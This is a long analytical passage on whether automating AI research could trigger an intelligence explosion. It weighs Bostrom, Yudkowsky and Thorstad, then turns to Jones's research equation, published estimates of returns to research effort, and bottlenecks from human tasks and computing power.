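Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the growth exponent p is 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so p is 2 and growth is hyperbolic.

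In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. The same figures come out of

dI/dt = (ln 2/18) × I × (1 + I)

with time in months and I starting at 1. The 1 in the bracket represents outside researchers, whose constant effort equals the system's own at the start. The I beside it is the system's contribution, which soon dwarfs theirs.

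The argument needs a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall, and Bostrom appeals to Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each doubling added twice as many units of capacity as the last for the same work, so the effort per unit, or recalcitrance, must have halved. Thorstad replies that research effort had to grow eighteenfold to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. He adds that intelligence did not double along with hardware, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

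The first correction matters less than Thorstad thinks. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies hardware capacity about three-million-fold, so by the end each year added about three million times as many units of capacity for 18 times the effort. Effort per unit, which is how Bostrom defines recalcitrance, therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, the exponent would drop only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity in the strict sense. The second correction matters more, because if intelligence rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of capacity, equal gains in intelligence came to require 18 times as much effort, and the model no longer gives even exponential growth.

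### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much extra ability a mind gains by reinvesting its ability in its own improvement. He looks for evidence in natural selection, the only known process that has produced minds as capable as ours. He compares the return on reinvestment to the number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor goes on to produce. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, that number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Most neutrons were released immediately, but the reaction also needed the few released later to sustain itself. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny difference in returns can thus determine whether a reaction dies out or grows, and the delay in the loop determines how fast it grows.

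His evidence starts with the fossil record. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, later steps in human evolution should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size and traces such as tools and campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

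Yudkowsky's second clue is the human brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's total. If better neural "algorithms" had brought little further benefit, evolution could have kept the same ability in a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that improved algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. The fourfold increase is also evidence against the view that each step in ability requires an exponential increase in hardware.

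Evolution is slow and blind. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and spreading takes around 875 generations. Engineers can plan several changes at once and skip intermediate forms that would not work. Yudkowsky therefore expects progress to be easier for them than it was for evolution, and easier still for an AI that understands its own design.

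One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, so progress could have stayed steady even as returns fell. Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure probably rose, but argues that returns cannot have fallen far because mutations with very small benefits rarely spread. Another objection is that we see only a planet where evolution produced intelligence. He thinks a very unlikely step could therefore have occurred early in the history of life, but that the few million years between ape-like ancestors and humans were too short to include one.

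This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers millions of years. But even on Yudkowsky's reading, it doesn't establish a singularity in the strict sense. He allows that ability may have risen only in proportion to cumulative selection pressure, and seemed to accelerate because that pressure was increasing. If an AI's own ability supplied the pressure, its rate of improvement would be proportional to its ability, so growth would be exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires ability to rise more than proportionally with accumulated effort (if it rose with the square of effort, p would be 1.5). Exponential growth could still be extremely fast in a machine with a short generation time. But the evolutionary record ends at the human level, so it gives good reason to doubt that there is a barrier just below that level and much weaker reason to expect constant returns far above it.

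### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI could approach the human level, but he disputes the singularity hypothesis's claim about growth. He defines the hypothesis as the view that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny.

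He places the burden of proof on those who believe it. Sustained growth of this kind is rare, so it starts with a low probability that only strong evidence can raise. World population grew hyperbolically for much of the 20th century, and a 1960 model put its asymptote in 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

It is less clear how low the starting probability should be. Yudkowsky had already complained that people choose whichever comparison suits them. Kurzweil compares the singularity with Moore's law, the economist Robin Hanson compares it with the invention of agriculture, and one online critic compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Thorstad is right that believers need to provide an argument, but how strong it must be depends on which comparison one accepts.

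He gives four more reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single process that resists improvement can hold back the whole loop. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat chips give off, slow growth before they stop it. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources put into it. Transistors per chip increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

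This last argument is specific and hard to dismiss, but it depends on the choice of scale, because the linear gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo points and would look exponential if measured as odds of winning. Thorstad invites believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially. METR's time horizon is a candidate, subject to the doubts already raised about it.

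Thorstad makes two criticisms of Chalmers's Turing example. First, it comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it isn't evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms succeed against the example, but they do less to undermine Chalmers's conclusion, which allows decades for the last step. If each generation took one year and increased intelligence by a steady 10%, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 years without any acceleration. Chalmers could therefore be right about superintelligence even if the hypothesis Thorstad attacks were false.

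Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds that three describe ordinary progress. Engineers could tidy up an emulated brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, which humanity already has, or buy more hardware, but the gains from each would run out. The other two reasons are a single decisive insight in software and a sudden shift towards general reasoning. These seem to him to assume the explosion they are meant to explain. Both are possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that they are likely.

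### What the replies meet

When Harris summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers posted replies. These are informal comments, but some of them are substantial.

One reader objected that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can do most useful tasks and extra output can buy more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that diminishing returns were only one of its five grounds, never a decisive one, and that economic growth is a separate subject. The objection shows that diminishing returns alone can't rule out an explosion. The two subjects are also less separate than the defender suggests, because AI workers could do research as well as produce goods. However, the models assume that AI can replace people in nearly everything, which is a large part of the dispute.

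Another reader argued that developers can work around a bottleneck such as a shortage of data, either by using computing power to generate more or by finding algorithms that need less. This counters the claim that one slow component must stop everything, though how far such substitution can go is an empirical question. A third reader asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved enormously by playing against itself, but the rules of a game determine immediately who has won, and research results can rarely be scored with such speed and certainty.

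The same reader suggested that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since our scientific ability is a by-product of skills such as simple tool use. If so, intelligence could rise well above the human level. That supports Chalmers's second premise, but it doesn't show that gains stay proportional as intelligence increases.

The reader also asked what evidence would persuade Thorstad, short of the event itself. The challenge is fair, because every observation is local in his sense and he could reject each one. A series of observations would be harder to reject. If the gain shrank by a tenth with each generation, a loop that began with a 10% gain would produce only 6.6% in its fifth generation, and careful measurement might detect the decline. Steady gains over many generations would favour Chalmers, though they could not prove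 that later gains would be as large. None of the replies defends the Turing example or Bostrom's reading of Moore's law.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chalmers and Bostrom both write as if intelligence were a single number. There is some basis for this in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Machine abilities don't go together in this way. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician but can do only arithmetic, and AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but cannot hold a conversation. Even systems with much broader abilities are uneven in the way Riemer and Peter describe.

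This causes trouble for Chalmers's levels. Suppose a system surpasses every expert at eight tasks out of ten and fails at the other two. Whether it counts as AI+ depends on how much weight each task gets, which Chalmers doesn't specify. There may then be no particular moment at which a system reaches AI+ and the third premise begins to apply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is true, but it doesn't show that gains in what is measured would lead to further gains.

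He has a better answer, which doesn't rely on intelligence. The argument needs only some ability G, such as programming ability, where people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and a system with more G can create systems with proportionally more again. He then adds a second ability H, one that people care about, and assumes that enough G will always bring more H. If all this holds and no defeater intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it.

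The ability to do AI research is the natural choice for G. It answers Thorstad's complaint that the argument confuses intelligence with design ability, since the restated argument mentions only design ability. It also makes much of the unevenness irrelevant, because a system that cannot fold laundry or write a good novel could still build a better AI researcher. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might improve itself to the human level if it were exceptionally good at programming. However, the Turing example fits the restated argument no better than the original. As Thorstad notes, Turing's computer could not design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was large.

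Under the restatement, the problem of unevenness also recurs within research. Making a better AI researcher requires writing code, choosing which experiments to run, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what the new system should be good at. If G is programming alone, a large gain in G may produce only a small gain in the next system's G, in which case the proportionality thesis fails. If G covers everything that research requires, the thesis is more plausible, but G is then a bundle of abilities that may improve at very different rates. This broader G is also harder to measure and starts to resemble the general intelligence that the restatement was supposed to replace.

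The consequences of an explosion in research ability depend on H. Chalmers thinks research ability is more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to wisdom or happiness. The link can be indirect, since a system may be able to build another that does what it cannot. AlphaZero's designers, for example, could not beat it at chess. Similarly, an AI that was excellent at AI research but poor at medicine might build one that was excellent at medicine, provided it had some way to tell good medicine from bad.

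## Diminishing returns to research

Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find. Even if they do, research done by machines could still speed up, because more and more machines would be looking for ideas. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation that yields a single number, the returns to research effort (r). Much of the recent debate about an intelligence explosion is about the size of r.

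### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, which can stand for the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a type of software. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

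The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers often duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, which puts λ below 1. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given staff can achieve.

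The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When research input grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast, so A doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. (Yearly and cumulative effort double equally often on this path.) If research input stops growing and β is positive, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Lasting exponential growth in this model therefore requires research input to keep growing.

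### Eighteen times the researchers

Jones later helped to test how fast ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across a range of US industries, products and firms. For each case, they tracked the results, such as the density of computer chips, and the research behind them over time. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages.

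In every case they studied, research effort had risen steeply while progress per researcher had fallen. Thorstad uses their best-known figure, the eighteenfold rise in researchers behind Moore's law, to argue against Bostrom. In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Assuming λ is 1, they estimate β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value of β, each doubling of productivity multiplies the number of researchers needed for the same percentage growth by more than eight.

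The chip figures favor an intelligence explosion, though people often cite these results against one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, in the sense that β is above zero, but each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of density. This did not lead to an explosion because people did the research, and better chips did not produce more people.

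The economy-wide estimate is uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got an r of about 0.25 when they assumed that λ is positive, but they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity rise together so closely that 66 yearly observations are only about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent ones would be. It would be strange if researchers made no difference, but the evidence that they drove the growth has to come from elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues also had to leave out cases, including the falling price of light, because they could not tell which research to count.

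### When the researchers are software

Human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies that might be. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than current systems do.

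More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If A is the efficiency of the software, the number of copies is proportional to it, so I = kA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation again, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or in other words when r is larger than 1.

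In the simple case where λ is 1 and r is 1.26, doubling cumulative research makes AI 2^1.26, or about 2.4, times as efficient, so the automated workforce becomes 2.4 times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last, but the larger workforce finishes it sooner. When r is 0.83, the workforce grows only about 1.8-fold, less than the twofold growth needed to keep pace, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

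| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of workforce per doubling of research | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Time for 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 13.5 | 12 | 10 |
| 5th doubling | 19.2 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 10th doubling | 34.7 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Workforce after ten doublings | 315-fold | 1,024-fold | 6,200-fold |
| Time for all ten | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |

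The derivation treats every software gain as if it added copies. Some gains instead make each copy more capable, and for these Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore adds a second condition, on the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

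### Published estimates

The most detailed estimate for software comes from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into the reduction in computing power needed for a given level of play, and used the number of tests its developers ran per day as the research input. With 255 observations, they found λ to be 0.39 and β to be 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Stockfish is their only software case with detailed data over time. For four other fields, they had only a single overall rate of progress each, which they combined with deliberately vague starting assumptions.

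Tadepalli lists several later estimates alongside a new one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) divided efficiency growth in several fields by growth in research input. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision, the automated analysis of images. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) covered three branches of AI research and measured input by the number of people publishing in each.

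| Source | Field | Method | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Fit to detailed time series | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Same | Computer vision | One growth rate plus prior assumptions | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Same | Reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) | Same | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Same | Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | Same | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Same | Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Same | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
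| Eth and Davidson | Several | Efficiency growth divided by input growth | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Based on past efficiency gains | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Historical data, authors as input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Same | Computer vision | Same | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Efficiency growth divided by staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

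Most of the intervals cover 90% or 95% of the probability. All but one of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the intervals with a central estimate lie entirely above 1. The estimates are not fully independent, since three concern computer vision and several count researchers in the same way. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a default of 1.25, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues.

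The chess estimate rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but it leaves room for a very large speed-up. If full automation suddenly made the workforce a thousand times larger, with λ and β as in chess, progress would immediately run about 15 times as fast. Each later doubling of efficiency would slow it by about 6%, so efficiency would have to double some 46 times before progress returned to its original pace. The software would probably run into some other limit long before then. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 may matter less than how much a sudden increase in the workforce speeds up progress, which depends on λ.

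### Why the data pin r down so poorly

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input, but the result can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full time series. The method is reliable if both series have grown steadily for a long time, which is rare in young fields.

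It is also unclear who should count as a researcher. In Tadepalli's baseline, staff at the leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency grows about 2.5-fold, so r is barely more than 1. If academics and engineers elsewhere contributed to the same gains, and this broader group grew by only 50% a year, the same efficiency data would imply an r of about 2.3. Ho and Whitfill count published authors, which leaves out company researchers who don't publish. People also move into fields that look promising, so rapid progress may attract researchers as well as result from their work.

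Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. In Tadepalli's simulations they range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, enough to move r from 0.5 to 2.3 even if we knew exactly how fast staff had grown. r was above 1 in 56% of the simulated cases.

Most studies of efficiency measure the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run the model. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is closer to what the argument requires, although the data cover only a few openly available models over a short period.

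A more serious problem is that the number of chips grew rapidly during the same years. Some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Analyses of past data may therefore attribute to researchers gains that only additional chips made possible. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, happen without those additional chips, so Chan and colleagues expect this bias to make the existing estimates too high.

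Other errors may make estimates of the returns to research too low. Most estimates leave out better tools for using a model and improvements made after its main training. Greater ability may also be worth more than a larger number of copies, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. It is hard to say which errors are larger. We would learn more from an experiment that varied the number of researchers while holding the supply of chips fixed than from reanalyzing the same historical data.

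Even a good estimate for the past might not hold for long. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data and choosing a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. Jones's equation allows for ideas getting harder at a steady rate, so using up easy gains doesn't in itself lower r. For r to fall, the remaining ideas must run out faster than the equation assumes. Chan and colleagues accept that this must happen eventually, because physics limits how efficient any computation can be, but nobody knows how close that point is. (Davidson and Houlden simulate how far progress might go before then.)

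### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held. The central values for r, between 1.2 and 1.9, correspond on average to a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. After about eight and a half doublings, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace for training efficiency, the tenfold speedup would take about 17 months to reach.

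The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, that λ and β stay constant, and that neither chips nor data run short. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI copies.

The range of r implies a wide range of dates. With β fixed at 1.01, progress would reach the tenfold pace in about nine months if r is 1.9 and in about 31 months if r is 1.2. The dates also depend on λ and β separately, because the growth rate rises with the difference between them and r is only their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in each other's way. Economists usually assume the opposite. Erdil and colleagues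 cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ above 1. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only λ and β.

| Assumptions | λ | β | r | Doublings before pace is tenfold | Total rise in efficiency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 months |
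| Same r, with λ at 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 11.9 | 3,700-fold | 23 months |
| *GATE* defaults | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 41.5 | 3-trillion-fold | over 6 years |

Capping λ at 1 delays the tenfold pace by only six months. With the *GATE* defaults, however, efficiency would have to rise three-trillion-fold first, with r staying above 1 throughout, and it would very likely hit a physical limit before then. An r of 1.25 can therefore lead to a dramatic acceleration within a few years, or physical limits can prevent one. The data barely distinguish these cases; for computer vision, for example, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

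### Rising costs and the limits of working in parallel

In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more research money than the last, according to Noah Smith's summary in his newsletter, Noahpinion. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

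This is a reason to doubt that β is close to zero, and the higher β is, the harder it is for λ to exceed it. But rising costs alone don't show that r is below 1. The cost of each doubling of chip density rose for decades while r stayed at around 5. And if a unit of progress is a fixed number of points on a logarithmic index, its cost rises whenever β is positive, whether r is 0.8 or 1.8. To rule out an explosion, Garicano and Imas would have to show more than rising difficulty. They would need the much stronger claim that difficulty rises faster than an automated workforce could grow.

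Another doubt is whether λ is constant, as Jones's equation assumes. If it is, a thousandfold increase in researchers always speeds up research by the same factor, however many there already are. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's 2026 paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*, warn that the models may fail for extremely large workforces. Some problems have to be solved in steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

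A ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once would remove the singularity from the model, whatever r was in the past. Once the workforce reached that ceiling, more copies would add nothing. With β at 1.01, efficiency would then rise by roughly the same amount each year instead of by a growing percentage.

The height of the ceiling then determines how much research accelerates before reaching it. In Chan and colleagues' example, the workforce grows about 370-fold before the pace is ten times today's, and with λ at 1.40 it has to do about 3,900 times as much research per month. That would be a very large increase for work that people now organise in teams of dozens or hundreds. Software researchers would have one advantage over a larger human staff, because a company could use some of its efficiency gains to make each copy think faster. Faster thinking reduces the time needed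 for steps that must be done in sequence, which adding workers cannot do, but only until chip speed or the time an experiment takes becomes the limit.

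## Bottlenecks from human tasks, compute and waiting time

Millions of AI researchers speed up research only if they can supply whatever it lacks. The calculations based on Jones's equation assume they can, by treating research effort as a single quantity that AI can provide in full. In practice, people may still have to do some tasks for years, experiments need chips, and a training run takes months no matter how many researchers are waiting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and the computing power for experiments, for training, and for running the AI researchers. How much a shortage matters depends on how well the other inputs can make up for it.

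### How one task can limit the rest

Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how easily one input or task can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs complement each other, and the scarce one limits total output.

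Suppose a project passes through ten equally sized teams in sequence, and each takes one day. AI then makes nine of the steps instantaneous. The project now takes one day instead of ten, so research runs ten times as fast. If the nine idle teams join the tenth and finish its step in a tenth of a day, research runs 100 times as fast. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between steps (σ) of 0.5.

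When σ is 0, production requires all ten tasks in fixed proportions, so an unlimited supply of nine of them does not raise output by itself. Output rises only when the people who used to do those nine tasks move to the tenth, and then it rises tenfold.

In general, if AI can do a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts and the whole human staff moves to the rest, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

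(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

For an automated share of 90%, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0 and 100 when σ is 0.5. The table shows it for other values.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 316 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 5,600 | 1 million | 10^15 |

Whether a few human tasks will hold everything back therefore depends on the value of σ. At 90% automation, the ceiling is low enough to matter if σ is 0.2 but almost irrelevant if σ is 0.8. The ceiling also applies to research effort, and progress may speed up by less than effort rises. If λ is 0.4, as in the chess data, a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress about six times as fast.

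The economist William Baumol described the underlying effect in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts become relatively more expensive, and the tasks that machines barely improve take up a growing share of all costs. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a 2019 model of automation by AI. Tadepalli explains that they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, because rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind.

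Charles Jones expects "weak links", such as tasks that people must still do, to delay any large acceleration of the economy. In research, for example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) likewise finds that weak links restrain a growth explosion in a model of the US economy.

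### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

Tadepalli's October 2026 model applies the same reasoning to AI research, with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips. Progress in AI can help research by raising capability or efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, the α of the formula above. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks, so it determines the size of the automated workforce. Tadepalli treats doing a single task well and doing it with little compute as interchangeable, so getting better at a task AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

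The next table shows the model's total research effort when σ is 0.5, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI workers per human | 100 per human | 1,000 per human | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 1 million |

Efficiency and capability can't replace each other. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, going from 100 to 1,000 AI workers per human less than doubles research effort, because the tasks left to humans already limit the pace. With only ten AI workers per human, automating more than 90% of the tasks adds almost nothing, because it spreads the same workers over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth among automated researchers, without which progress would slow as ideas get harder to find.

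An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the automated workforce and the ceiling set by human tasks. For the workforce, this is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1. For the ceiling, the share of tasks only humans can do must shrink quickly enough. With each doubling of research, that share must fall by more than half if σ is 0, or by more than 29% if σ is 0.5. If both conditions hold permanently, the model produces a singularity in the strict sense, even though some tasks still require humans at every date before it.

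The model also implies that the usual equation gives a reasonable lower bound on progress only once AI does all the research. Ord calls this equation a model of a labour explosion, because it makes AI researchers more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also choose to work on its own intelligence. But while some research still depends on humans, a growing supply of AI labour can run into the ceiling, and progress can fall below that bound.

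### From task lengths to an automated share

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers how fast the automated share of the work rises from METR's time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. As the horizon grows, AI automates more of the work, and how much more depends on how working hours are divided between short and long tasks.

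Tadepalli estimated this division from METR's timings of skilled people on 96 tasks. Above four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−k), where k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining work. If people still did 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4% and another with 1.6%.

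Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which could not be relied on in a software intelligence explosion. With σ at 0.61, the default in *GATE*, and the same staff growth as in Tadepalli's estimate of r, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of cumulative research. The corresponding figure for efficiency is r itself, 1.07. Both figures are above 1, but only the capability figure is well above it.

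The 3.45 figure depends on thin data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so the formula extrapolates from tasks that take hours to projects that take months. When Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, k drops to 0.52, and a doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. That change alone would reduce the 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead would also reduce it to about 1.4, and making both changes would reduce it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, which real research often lacks.

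Task length may also be the wrong measure for some tasks. A good researcher can decide which hypothesis to test in a few minutes, but Jones considers this the kind of task that people will keep doing. If the tasks left to people are short, a longer time horizon doesn't show that AI has taken them over.

### Why 49% is not a probability

The two estimates depend on six uncertain inputs: the growth rates of efficiency, staff and the time horizon, the share of horizon growth due to software, k, and σ. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of these inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

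Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges, which were a matter of judgement. The median of the smaller of the two returns is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, so shifting the ranges slightly would change the percentage a lot. The data describe past AI development, when people did nearly all the research and the supply of chips was growing. All 200,000 draws also use the same model, so if it omits something important, every draw does too.

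The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency growth is the most important input to measure. Efficiency is the smaller of the two returns in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove 24%.

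Tadepalli acknowledges two large omissions from the model. First, AI may come to choose research directions better than any human. Some forecasts rely heavily on this possibility, but the model can represent it only as an efficiency gain on one task. Second, the model assumes that chips only run AI researchers, so it leaves out the compute that experiments need. Including that compute would make an explosion less likely.

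### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea for a better algorithm. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a few thousand people use now, each could test very little. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. How much this would help depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

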